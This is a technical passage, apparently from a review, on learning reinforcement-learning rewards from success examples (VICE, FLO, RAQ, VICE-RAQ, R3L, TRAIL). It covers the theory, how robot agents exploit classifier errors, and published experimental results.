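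Exact inference can favour risky actions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action leads to a state of value 0 with probability 10% and otherwise to a state of value −10, while another always leads to a state of value −4. The first action is worth −9 on average. But exact inference averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives log(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × exp(−10)) = −2.3, so the gamble ranks above the certain −4. This is the right choice if "yes" stands for a real event that has to happen at every step, because the gamble has the higher chance of success (10% against 2%), but it is reckless if the reward is a score to add up. Levine and Fu and colleagues both avoid this by using variational inference, which searches for the best approximation within a restricted family. Here the family lets the policy vary but holds the laws of the environment fixed, so the agent can't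 plan as if good luck were guaranteed. The agent then maximises expected total reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions.

In Levine's tutorial, the variable means only that a step was "optimal". Fu and colleagues use the variable, which they call e, to represent an event the user cares about, such as the floor being clean. This is why their reward is log p(e=1|s,a). The user no longer has to invent a number for each state, but does have to decide when the event should happen.

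### Three things to ask for

Fu and colleagues call these choices queries. The ALL query specifies that the event happens at every time step, which suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from colliding. The AT query specifies that it happens at one chosen time, such as the end of an episode. The ANY query specifies that it happens at least once.

Each query has its own rule for computing Q from the value of the next state s′, where E is the average over the possible next states. For ALL, the rule is

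Q(s,a) = log p(e=1|s,a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

In words, the event must happen now and also at every later step, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. This is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with log p(e=1|s,a) as the reward. AT uses the same rule but counts the reward only at the chosen time. For ANY, the rule is

Q(s,a) = log( p(e=1|s,a) + p(e=0|s,a) × E[exp(V(s′))] )

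Here the event either happens now or, if it doesn't, it can still happen later. No ordinary sum of rewards gives this rule.

The best behaviour can depend on the query. For example, in a three-step episode, one route might have a 50% chance of the event at each step, while another has little chance of it until the last step.

| Query | Chances of 50%, 50%, 50% | Chances of 5%, 5%, 95% |
|---|---|---|
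| ALL | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| AT the last step | 50% | 95% |
| ANY | 87.5% | 95.5% |

For a task such as opening a drawer, the user clearly wants the second route. ALL rejects it because the drawer is still closed at the two early steps, when nobody expected it to be open.

ANY resembles the familiar set-up in which the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and the episode ends, but it needs only a probability instead of a way to detect the goal. It assumes that, once the state is known, the event has an independent chance of happening at every step. A hidden fact that stays fixed breaks this assumption, and the agent can exploit that. For example, if an image leaves a 5% chance that a door is latched, an agent that waits in front of the door for 100 steps scores 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, under ANY, although waiting does nothing to the latch.

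Discounting also affects the two queries differently. Fu and colleagues model a discount factor γ as a 1 − γ chance, at every step, that the agent enters an absorbing state. Under ALL, the absorbing state has a reward of zero, as if the event were certain there. Every other reward is zero or negative, so ending early benefits the agent. Kostrikov and colleagues described the same bias for log D. Under ANY, the event can never happen in the absorbing state, so the agent has a reason to make it happen quickly.

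### Why outcomes are enough

All this assumes that p(e=1|s,a) is known. To learn it, Fu and colleagues fit a model that makes the user's examples as probable as possible. The query determines what kind of examples the user must provide.

Under ALL, the event happens at every step of the user's trajectories, so the user must supply whole trajectories as examples. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which needs demonstrations. In the corridor, a demonstrator walking from cell 1 to cell 10 supplies all ten cells as examples of the event. Under AT, the examples are the states at the chosen time, and under ANY they are the states in which the event first happened. In both cases the user can leave out the earlier states, and in the corridor would supply only cell 10.

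The theory is stricter about examples than most practice is. A photograph of a drawer that has been open for an hour, for instance, isn't a sample of the moment it first opened. Fu and colleagues themselves tested the ALL query with success states alone, although by their own argument it requires demonstrations. An agent trained that way has to be in a success state at every step, which is impossible at the start of an episode. In practice, it should reach a success state quickly and stay there.

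### The training loop

The algorithm begins with the success examples, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Label all of them as failures, whether or not the agent succeeded.
3. Train the discriminator to tell them from the success examples.
4. Update the policy to do better on the chosen query, using the discriminator's new estimate of the event probability.

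The discriminator has the form that Fu, Luo and Levine gave it in AIRL, with the event probability, up to a constant factor, in place of exp(f):

D(s,a) = p(e=1|s,a) / (p(e=1|s,a) + π(a|s))

As in AIRL, the policy's reward then simplifies, here to log p(e=1|s,a) − log π(a|s). Because the formula for D contains π(a|s), every success example must include an action as well as a state. Singh and colleagues call this unnatural for the user, who might have a picture of an open drawer but not know which motor command goes with it.

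The loop corrects the error that spoils a fixed classifier. In the corridor from the previous section, the classifier wrongly gives cells 7 and 8 high scores, and if it is fixed, the agent moves back and forth between them forever. Under VICE, the next batch of negatives consists largely of cells 7 and 8. Neither cell is in the success examples, so the discriminator lowers both scores and the agent no longer has a reason to stay. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the same explanation in *SERL*, a software package for training robots, and compare the loop to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and a second learns to spot them.

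VICE also doesn't need negatives from everywhere, because the agent's behaviour reveals which false positives it prefers, and the loop collects negatives exactly there.

If the discriminator trains only on the latest batch, cells 7 and 8 drop out of its data once the agent has left them, and their scores may drift up again. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of VICE that keeps all earlier negatives, which guards against this. Neither version helps if the false positive looks the same as a success. If latched and unlatched doors look identical in the camera images, every unlatched door among the negatives also lowers the score of the latched ones.

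### What the discriminator learns

Fu and colleagues point out a gap in their own derivation. The negatives are state-action pairs, and how often a pair appears depends on both how often the agent visits the state and how likely it is to choose the action there. The formula for D includes only the probability of the action, π(a|s), as if the agent visited all states equally often.

A flexible network makes up for the missing factor. Write π(s) for the share of its time that the current agent spends in state s, and p₊(s,a) for how often a pair occurs among the success examples. If the discriminator trains to the optimum, the part that is supposed to be log p(e=1|s,a) becomes, up to a constant,

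log p₊(s,a) − log π(s)

The event probability should depend only on the task, but this expression changes whenever the agent changes. *f-IRL* (2020) makes the same objection to AIRL, arguing that a function of the current policy can't serve as a stationary reward. Singh and colleagues state that VICE recovers the log-probability of the event at convergence, but this holds only if one ignores the missing factor.

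The effect is easiest to see when the discriminator looks at states alone, as it does in many later implementations. For the ideal discriminator, the reward log D − log(1 − D) is the logarithm of a density ratio, as Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show for pairs of states and actions. *Braxlines* (2021), a toolkit for designing the behaviour of simulated agents, gives the version for states:

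r(s) = log p₊(s) − log π(s)

In the corridor, all the success examples are in cell 10, so p₊ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The reward in cell 10 is −log π(10), which depends only on how much time the agent already spends there.

| Share of time in cell 10 | D in cell 10 | Reward in cell 10 | Share × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
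| 90% | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The reward in cells 1 to 9 is always log 0, or minus infinity, though a real network outputs a large negative number instead.

### A reward that fades with success

The reward for finishing the task falls from 4.6 to zero as the agent learns to finish it. The last column of the table shows that the total reward the agent collects in cell 10 rises at first and then falls. An engineer who watches only the learned reward could therefore mistake a nearly perfect agent for a beginner, and needs another measure of success. With log D as the reward, which is how Li and colleagues describe VICE, the reward in cell 10 falls much less, from −0.01 to −0.69.

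The fading reward does no harm in the corridor if the discriminator is ideal, because zero is still far higher than the reward in the other cells, but it can do harm with a real network. Once the agent spends nearly all its time in cell 10, the other cells hardly appear among the negatives, so little in the training keeps their scores low. Cell 10's score is only 0.5 by then, and if another cell's score drifts above that, the agent goes there instead until the next round of negatives corrects the score. Training may therefore never quite settle. The cause is step 2 of the loop, which labels real successes as failures. From 2019 on, other methods tried to avoid or soften that label.

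When there are several ways to succeed, the fading also leads the robot to copy the user's mix of outcomes. In the earlier example, the user supplied 80 images of an object on a high shelf and 20 of one on a low shelf. While the robot puts 10% of its objects on the high shelf, the odds are 8.0 for the high shelf and 0.22 for the low one, so it starts to use the high shelf more. At 80%, both odds are 1 and the reward favors neither shelf. Above 80%, the low shelf has the higher odds. The robot therefore settles at the user's ratio even if one shelf is twice as reliable as the other. Fu and colleagues describe their aim in learning the event probabilities as imitation, so this is arguably what they intended, but a user who wants objects put away probably doesn't care about the ratio.

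Eysenbach and colleagues saw a related effect when they tested their own method on a navigation task with two groups of success examples. When the agent's stored experience was a fixed set of evenly spread states, the agent went to the nearer group. When they kept adding fresh experience, the scores of frequently visited success states fell and the agent visited both groups. They regard this as useful because such an agent still works if some of the examples are wrong.

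### No slope towards the goal

An agent that starts in cell 1 and has never reached cell 10 gets the same reward in cell 2 as in cell 9, because the ideal discriminator classifies both as failures with equal confidence. The agent has to find the goal by chance, as it would with a reward of 1 in cell 10 and 0 elsewhere. Retraining the discriminator on more negatives doesn't help, because it only increases that confidence.

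Li and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the top left corner and the examples of success are in the bottom right. Early in training, the classifier may draw a sharp boundary anywhere between the two and assign almost zero probability of success to every state the agent can reach. They note that generative adversarial networks have the same problem, because a perfect discriminator gives the generator nothing to learn from.

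A real discriminator is imperfect, and its errors can help the agent. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a state that looks somewhat like a success may score somewhat higher. In the corridor, a network that takes the cell number as input could well produce scores that rise from cell 1 to cell 10. The formula also provides weaker guidance by giving higher rewards for cells the agent seldom visits. Suppose the discriminator behaves as if p₊ were 0.001 in each of cells 1 to 9. A cell where the agent spends half its time then has a reward of −6.2, and a cell where it spends 1% of its time has a reward of −2.3. This bonus helps the agent explore but does not direct it towards cell 10.

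Guidance from similarity can also mislead the agent. Li and colleagues found that common ways of smoothing a classifier, such as stopping its training early, produced false peaks in the reward in their maze. The VICE agent moved to places that were close to the goal in a straight line and got stuck behind a wall. VICE's guidance is therefore useful only if states that look like success are also a short path from it. Methods that reward the agent for uncertainty, from 2019 on, are designed to provide a reward that rises toward the goal.

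### Testing the queries

Fu and colleagues first compared ANY and ALL without a learned reward, on two simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot has to move to a target position, and in Lobber, an arm has to throw a block to a target position. They defined the event probability by hand as a function of distance, with a value of 1 at the target that fell towards zero further away. Each result comes from five trials.

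| Task and query | Average distance to target | Smallest distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ANY | 1.35 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah, ALL | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 8.95 | 5.41 |
| Lobber, ANY | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Lobber, ALL | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Lobber, random actions | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that ANY gets closer to the target at its best moment, while ALL does as well on average. The theory predicts this, since ALL penalises every step spent away from the target and ANY depends on the best chance of reaching it. The numbers support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. For HalfCheetah under ALL, the smallest distance is larger than the average distance. This is impossible if both describe the same attempts, so at least one figure is wrong or measures something else. For Lobber, the gap of 0.11 between the queries is about half the reported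 spread between trials, roughly 0.2 for both.

### Testing the learned reward

The main experiments compare VICE with a fixed classifier and with a true binary reward, which is 1 whenever the agent is inside a goal region and 0 otherwise. Three simulated tasks served as tests:

- In Maze, a small object moves through a maze to a goal. The agent sees an overhead image of 64 by 64 pixels, and VICE had 1,000 success states.
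- In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a goal 3 metres away. The agent reads joint angles and coordinates directly, and VICE had 500 success states.
- In Pusher, a robot arm with seven joints pushes a cylinder to a goal. The agent sees images and also reads the arm's joints, and VICE had 10,000 success states.

The fixed classifier was trained on equal numbers of success states and states from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials (lower is better), with the spread between trials in brackets.

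| Task and query | VICE | Fixed classifier | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant, ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant, ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

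VICE beat the fixed classifier on every task, by a wide margin on Ant and Pusher. The ant began 3 metres from its goal. With the fixed classifier, it made hardly any progress under ALL and ended further away than it started under ANY. The choice of query mattered much less, as VICE scored almost the same with ALL as with ANY, although only ANY matches the kind of data it had.

The results fit the argument about exploitation, but final distances don't show why the fixed classifier failed. Its agent may have settled in states wrongly classified as successes, or the reward may have been too flat to guide it. The fixed classifier was also a weak baseline, because all its negatives came from a random policy, which never produces the near misses of a half-trained agent. VICE might have a smaller lead over a fixed classifier trained on negatives that a person had chosen carefully.

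### How a learned reward can beat the true one

VICE also beat the true binary reward on Ant and Pusher, even though it has to infer what counts as success. The binary reward is correct but gives the agent little to learn from, because it stays at zero until the agent enters the goal region, and an untrained ant seldom crawls 3 metres in the right direction. On Ant, the spread of results with the binary reward was about as large as their average or larger, as one would expect if some trials found the goal and others never did. VICE's output seems to have varied smoothly enough to guide the agent before its first success. On Pusher, Fu and colleagues found that VICE did about as well as the hand-written reward based on the distances between arm, object and target.

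The VICE paper describes its method as succeeding with much weaker supervision than the binary reward. This is only partly fair, because the two kinds of supervision contain different information. The binary reward can confirm a success, which VICE never can, but it reveals where the goal is only once the agent gets there. The 500 success states show the agent roughly where the goal is before it takes a step, which is more useful when the hard part of a task is finding the goal. The evidence is also stronger for Pusher, where the gap is large compared with the spread, than for Ant under ANY, where the results of five trials vary too much to be conclusive.

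In Maze, by contrast, the binary reward did better. It reached 0.11 with almost no spread across trials, while VICE averaged about 0.2 and varied a lot. The maze was small enough for an agent to find the goal by wandering, and after that an exact reward that never fades is hard to improve on. The walls may also have hurt VICE, since a position just behind a wall looks close to success in an overhead image. That would fit what Li and colleagues later saw in larger mazes.

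A later test suggests that VICE's advantage is limited to sparse rewards, and that training is faster with a hand-written reward that rises towards the goal, where an engineer can measure the object and write one. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object into a given position. With the object's position as input and a fresh start for every attempt, VICE needed about 700,000 steps to reach their threshold, compared with about 200,000 for a hand-written reward that used the true position. Without fresh starts, VICE needed 1 million steps and the hand-written reward needed 500,000.

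The original algorithm needs more data than is practical to collect on a physical robot. It learns on-policy, and for Ant and Pusher it ran 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 10 million steps in all. With few success examples, the discriminator can memorise them and classify new successes as failures if they differ slightly. Singh and colleagues report that VICE therefore usually needs a large set of examples, around 50,000 when the agent works from images. Collecting that many successes, each with an action attached, probably requires already having a way to do the task.

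## Fewer examples and checks by a person, 2018 to 2020

The original VICE experiments used up to 10,000 success examples per task, and few people would want to stage thousands of successes for every new task. (Singh and colleagues give the figure as 50,000 in one place and several thousand elsewhere in the same paper.) Between 2018 and 2020, the Berkeley researchers behind VICE reduced the number in two ways. One method trained a classifier on many related tasks in advance, so that a new task needed only five success examples. The other started with 80 examples and had a person answer yes or no to a few dozen images during training. The researchers then tried to remove the need for a person to reset the scene after every attempt.

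### Learning from other tasks

Many tasks have a similar structure. Whether a fork is to the right of a plate depends on their relative positions, not on where the robot's arm is. The same is true of a cup and a saucer. A classifier that has learned this from other objects should need only a few images to learn a new arrangement.

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, built such a classifier with a method they call FLO, for few-shot learning of objectives. Let f(o; θ) be the estimated probability that image o shows a success, where θ stands for all the weights of the network. For a new task, the user supplies five success images, o₁ to o₅, and the program adjusts the weights by a step of gradient descent:

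θ′ = θ + α ∇ Σ log f(oₖ; θ)

The step raises the scores of the five images, and α sets the size of the step. From ordinary starting weights, the step would be useless because it could also raise the score of every other image. FLO therefore looks for starting weights from which the step gives a good classifier, a process called meta-learning. For each training task, the program draws a few successes, takes the step, and measures the adjusted classifier's errors on other successes and failures from the same task. It then changes θ to reduce these errors across all the tasks. Meta-learning needs labelled failures, but the user who later adds a new task doesn't have to supply any.

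The training data for the real robot covered 122 arrangements of two objects, with about 25 successes and 45 failures each and 5,490 different images in all. The arm was in a random position in each image, so the classifier could learn to ignore it. The simulated tests used 11,800 images for shaping a rope and 10,200 for finding objects in a 3D environment. FLO thus reduces the work for each new task but requires a lot of labelling at the start. Labelling 5,490 images for a single task would save no work compared with VICE, but over a hundred new tasks it comes to 55 images each, plus the five examples. Some of the labels also take almost no work to produce. For the rope, the program used the successes of one task as failures for another.

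To limit the harm from false positives, Xie and colleagues used the classifier's output as the reward only when it was above a threshold, and set the reward to zero otherwise. They chose the threshold on tasks set aside for this purpose. The threshold removes the reward for doubtful states, but it also removes most of the reward shaping, since an agent far from success receives zero reward.

The experiments compared FLO with two simpler rewards based on distance to the nearest of the five examples. One measured the distance between raw pixels and the other between compressed versions of the images. The rope experiments also tested a reward computed from the true positions of the rope's beads.

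| Test | FLO | Pixel distance | Compressed-image distance | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope: median distance to the goal shape (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Navigation: success rate over 45 trials | 77.8% | 33.0% | 44.0% | – |

The navigation test required the easier kind of generalisation, because the target objects had all appeared in training and only their combinations and positions were new. In the real-robot test, all the objects were new. The robot chose its moves with a model that predicts future camera images, and the classifier scored the predictions. Over 20 tasks, FLO succeeded much more often than the distance rewards. With pixel distance, the robot mostly moved its arm to match the arm in the example image and ignored the objects.

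The planner caused about half of FLO's failures on single arrangements, for instance when a plan succeeded in the predicted images but not in reality. Xie and colleagues estimate that the planner could achieve at least 85% of these tasks with a suitable reward, which would put FLO's success rate at roughly 70% or above. The classifier's most common problem was unfamiliar objects elsewhere in the scene.

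The threshold did not stop the policy from exploiting the classifier. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the learned policy earned a high reward without producing the right shape. A threshold can't help when a false positive scores above it, and FLO's classifier stays fixed once it has adapted to the task. Xie and colleagues suggested retraining the classifier on the agent's own failures, as VICE does.

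Later systems need no examples of the new task, because they rely on models trained on far broader data. *TOPReward* (2026) used a general vision-language model to score 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts, without learning from any success labels. A randomly chosen success would outscore a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time.

### Asking about the highest-scoring state

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it moved its arm in a peculiar way that was not in the classifier's training data, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0. Anyone looking at the camera image could have seen that the task was not done.

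Singh and colleagues built their method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), around such judgments. It starts with a success classifier trained on a small labelled set and uses log p(e=1|s) as the reward. At fixed intervals, the program picks the highest-scoring state the robot has visited since the last query and shows an image of it to a person, who answers whether the task is done. The program adds the image and the answer to the training set, trains the classifier further, and returns to reinforcement learning.

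Active learning, the study of which examples are worth labelling, usually suggests asking about the state whose score is closest to 50%, where the classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that it did not work very well. Their explanation is that the classifier mainly needs to avoid false positives, which are by definition among the states with high scores. The policy also seeks out high-scoring states, so an error there does the most damage.

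Suppose that in the corridor the classifier wrongly gives 0.95 in cells 7 and 8, where the agent is stepping back and forth, and 0.5 in cell 4. With an uncertainty query, the person labels cell 4 a failure, which improves the classifier in a cell where the agent was not going to stay. If the query instead goes to the state with the highest score, the person labels cell 7 or 8 a failure, and this removes the reward that keeps the agent there.

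High-scoring states are also the most likely to be real successes. Failures are easy to find in most tasks, so labeling a state is more useful if it might be a success.

### Making VICE practical for a robot

RAQ learns only from the states that a person labels, which are a tiny share of what the robot sees. VICE uses all of the robot's states as negatives, but the original version needed millions of steps of practice and an action for every success example. Singh and colleagues removed both requirements.

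They replaced VICE's on-policy algorithm with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The discriminator now draws its negatives from the whole replay buffer. Like Kostrikov and colleagues, they did not reweight the older states.

The old negatives help keep scores low for false positives that the agent no longer visits. They also make the reward for success fade more slowly. If the agent now spends all its time in cell 10, but only 30% of the stored states come from there, an ideal discriminator gives cell 10 a score of 1/(1 + 0.3), or 0.77. A discriminator trained only on current behaviour would give it 0.5. The score still falls towards 0.5 as successes fill the buffer.

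The program also fills in the actions that VICE's discriminator requires, so the user can supply plain photographs. For each success image, the program draws an action from the policy, as if the robot were in the state shown. Singh and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the end point of training, because by then the policy's actions match the expert's.

They also smoothed the classifier, so that its score would rise gradually on the way to success. A technique called mixup trains the network on blends of two images and of their labels:

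s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the program draws the weight λ at random between 0 and 1. In the corridor, where the input is the cell number, blending a success in cell 10 equally with a failure in cell 2 gives cell 6 with the label 0.5. Training on many such blends gives the network a score that rises steadily towards cell 10. With camera images, the blend is one picture laid faintly over another, so the effect on the states a robot passes through is harder to predict. In simulation, mixup greatly helped with opening a door and picking up a ball but made pushing slightly worse. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes mixup alongside other ways to keep a discriminator smooth, such as a penalty on steep gradients.

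Singh and colleagues combine this off-policy VICE with queries and call the result VICE-RAQ. If the person answers yes, the program adds the image to the success examples. If the answer is no, the program does nothing, because the image is already among the negatives.

This changes the purpose of the queries. In RAQ, a "no" answer corrects a false positive. VICE-RAQ uses negatives from the replay buffer to correct false positives, so a query helps only if the answer is "yes". Asking about the highest-scoring state still makes sense, but now because it is the most likely to add a new success example. The queries therefore don't help in an early phase when the robot never succeeds.

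A confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer, where the program labels it a failure. This hardly matters for a single image. With 100 success examples and 19,000 stored states, and each training batch drawing equally from both, the image appears as a success about 190 times as often as a failure. However, the program also labels as failures all the successes it never showed to the person.

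### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

The simulated tests started from only 10 success images per task, with five training runs for each method. The tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, opening a cabinet door, and lifting a tennis ball to a given spot. VICE-RAQ did best or tied for best on all three. VICE and VICE-RAQ solved pushing in every run, while RAQ, the fixed classifier and a true binary reward each succeeded in only some. On the door, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100%, VICE and RAQ succeeded in some runs, and the fixed classifier and the binary reward failed in almost all. Results for the ball were similar.

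Singh and colleagues then trained policies on a real Sawyer arm, with only colour images of 84 by 84 pixels as policy input and no joint angles. They supplied 80 success images for each task and tested each trained policy in 10 trials.

| Task | Practice | Queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
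| Draping a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

For the book task, the person supplied 80 images and labelled 75 more. The robot took about 19,000 steps, so the person judged about 0.4% of the states. The total of 155 images is far fewer than the 10,000 examples in the original pushing experiment, although the tasks and robots differ.

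The fixed classifier failed in all 30 trials, which is strong evidence against using it for these tasks. The comparison between the other methods is less certain, because a policy that succeeds 75% of the time would still pass all 10 trials about 6% of the time. Repeated trials of one policy also don't show how the result would change if the robot trained again, and in simulation VICE and RAQ varied a lot from run to run. The results are therefore too weak to conclude, for example, that RAQ suits pushing and VICE suits shelves. There is better evidence that the combination was more reliable than either method alone, since it did well both in simulation and on the robot.

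Two of the tasks show the advantages of a learned reward. For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward based on how close the gripper was to its final position. The gripper moved there in a straight line and the cloth did not end up over the box, because the reward did not depend on where the cloth was. In the book task, the shelf had several empty slots. The trained robot usually chose the nearest one, whereas a reward for matching a single goal image would have sent it to the same slot every time.

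### What the queries miss

A query about the highest-scoring state cannot find a success that the classifier scores low. Suppose the success images show books only in the left slot, and the robot once puts a book in the right slot, which is equally good. If that image scores 0.1 and another scores 0.6, the person is asked about the other image. Under RAQ, the score for the right slot stays too low. Under VICE-RAQ, the image is also added to the negatives, so training lowers its score further and the robot gets even less reward for using that slot. In the real experiment, Singh and colleagues avoided this by including successes in both positions among the 80 images. The user therefore has to know the different ways to succeed in advance and provide examples of each.

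Asking about random states instead would rarely help. If one low-scoring state in a thousand is an overlooked success, 50 random queries have only a 5% chance of finding one.

Queries also cover only states that the robot has visited. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) used a learned model of the environment to create hypothetical states and asked for labels on them. It combined four kinds of query: states with the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, the greatest disagreement among several classifiers, and the greatest difference from anything already labelled. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels in place of a person.

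Reddy and colleagues then removed one kind of query at a time. In a navigation task, only removing the queries based on disagreement hurt performance. In a car-racing game, the lowest-reward queries mattered most, because they supplied examples of driving off the road. The best kind of query therefore depends on the task, and Singh and colleagues' preference for the highest score may not hold generally. The two results on uncertainty may differ because Singh and colleagues used the output of a single classifier, which can be confidently wrong, while Reddy and colleagues measured how far several classifiers disagreed. None of the four kinds of query is designed specifically to find missed successes. Queries about unfamiliar states could reveal them, but the method needs a good model of the environment, which is hard to learn from images.

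Another limit is the time between the robot's queries, which was about three and a half minutes on the pushing task. Under RAQ, an agent that finds a new false positive just after a query can practise the wrong behaviour until the next query. If it finds several unrelated false positives in that time, a single answer may correct only one of them. A person who sees the same image as the classifier also can't judge what the image doesn't show, such as whether a door has latched.

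One remedy is to let the person decide when to give feedback. In *EvoHIL* (2026), a person confirms successes as they happen, and the classifier keeps learning from these confirmations. The person can therefore report a success that the classifier scored low. Every unconfirmed state counts as a failure in training, even if the classifier rewarded it, so the classifier cannot reinforce its own false positives. But successes that the person confirms late or overlooks are also labelled as failures, and someone has to keep watching. *PAKT* (2026) instead requires the human effort before training. Its classifier learns from about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures, including deliberate near misses, and then stays fixed.

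### Practice without resetting the scene

In the robot-arm experiments, a person still had to put the mug, cloth or book back after each attempt. Zhu and colleagues wanted a robot that could practise without anyone resetting the scene or answering queries. Their tasks for a three-fingered hand were turning a valve, sliding beads along a rod, and moving a loose object into a given position. They gave VICE 200 success images per task, which took less than an hour to collect.

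Off-policy VICE failed when run on images without resets. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time on the simulated task with the loose object. VICE reached the training threshold without resets when the policy received object positions. With images, the policy reached the threshold only with both resets and the true reward, after about 800,000 steps.

Even the good training scores without resets were misleading. Once the robot had brought the object to the goal, it tended to keep it there, so it scored well but hardly practised from anywhere else. When the researchers tested the policy from new starting positions, it did badly. Resets make the agent practise from the states in which it will later have to start. Staying at the goal also fills VICE's negative examples with successes, which probably weakens the reward further.

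Their system, R3L, makes two additions. The main one is a second policy, called a perturbation controller, which takes turns with the policy that learns the task and is rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states. To measure unfamiliarity, the program trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction is poor for states unlike those seen so far, so the size of the error serves as the reward. After the perturbation controller moves the object somewhere new, the task policy has to bring it back.

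The other addition is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. It learns by reconstructing images, without any reward. The policy takes this list as input instead of raw pixels, which makes the problem more like learning from object positions.

In simulation, with 10 training runs per method, R3L was the only method that solved all three tasks. Some simpler versions also did well on the easier tasks, but the loose object required both additions. Zhu and colleagues also tried a controller that returns the object to chosen starting positions, but its results depended heavily on which positions they chose.

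The experiments on the real hand covered valve turning and bead sliding, and used the perturbation controller but not the image compression. The robot learned to succeed from nearly all starting positions after about 5 hours of practice on one task and 17 on the other (the paper is inconsistent about which). VICE alone failed from most starting positions. These results support the perturbation controller on a real robot, but the evidence for image compression comes only from simulation.

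Later tests showed limits to the perturbation controller. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on simulated tasks with a given reward, so errors in a learned classifier could not affect the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.96 at moving a mug around a table, 0.54 at closing a door and 0.00 at inserting a peg. Ordinary training with frequent resets scored 0.80, 1.00 and 1.00 on the same tasks. On two harder tasks without demonstrations, lifting a light bulb and walking to a target in a pen, the controller did better than the other reset-free methods tested but worse than training with resets.

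*Self-Improving Robots* (2023) suggests that the results were weak because, in a large environment, a controller that seeks unfamiliar states can take the robot far from the goal, where practice is of little use. Inserting a peg is hard because very few of the unfamiliar states are near the hole. In 2024, *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* had the best overall results among reset-free methods on the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues introduced.

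## When the agent's successes are labelled as failures, 2018 to 2020

VICE and GAIL label everything the agent does as a failure, so as the agent improves, more and more of the negatives are really successes. This does limited damage in the corridor, where the score of cell 10 falls no lower than 0.5 because nothing distinguishes the user's cell 10 from the agent's. Camera images nearly always contain some detail that distinguishes the user's successes from the agent's, so the agent's successes can score lower than 0.5.

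Suppose the corridor agent is a robot that receives photographs instead of cell numbers, and the user took the five success examples in daylight while the robot practises under a lamp. Early in training, the discriminator can tell the success examples from the robot's photographs by either the position or the light. Once the robot spends most of its time in cell 10, only the light distinguishes them. A discriminator that relies on the light scores all the robot's states near zero, so the reward no longer depends on the task. A fixed classifier avoids this problem if a person labels its negatives. For *PAKT*, the person steering the robot held down a button while the task was in a completed state, and all the frames recorded without the button pressed became negatives.

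### Telling the classes apart by irrelevant details

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed this effect with a simulated arm that had to lift a red block. They used camera images and 100 human demonstrations. When they added two irrelevant blocks, GAIL's discriminator separated the demonstrations from the agent's attempts perfectly by memorising the blocks' 100 starting positions. It then scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5, meaning it classified correct human demonstrations as the agent's attempts. The agent did much better when its practice episodes started from the memorised positions, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell its attempts from the demonstrations.

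Making the discriminator simpler or smoother can't fully solve the problem. The discriminator needs the blocks' positions to detect a lift, and general smoothing doesn't specify which blocks to ignore. TRAIL, the method of Żołna and colleagues, gets this information from the first ten frames of each episode. Neither the person nor the agent has done anything yet, so any difference between the two sets of frames must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the training signal on them, so that the discriminator unlearns the difference. With the extra blocks, TRAIL's agent scored about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for a version of GAIL that differed only in lacking this constraint. TRAIL can't remove irrelevant differences that appear only later in an episode, such as the person moving the arm more smoothly than the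 agent.

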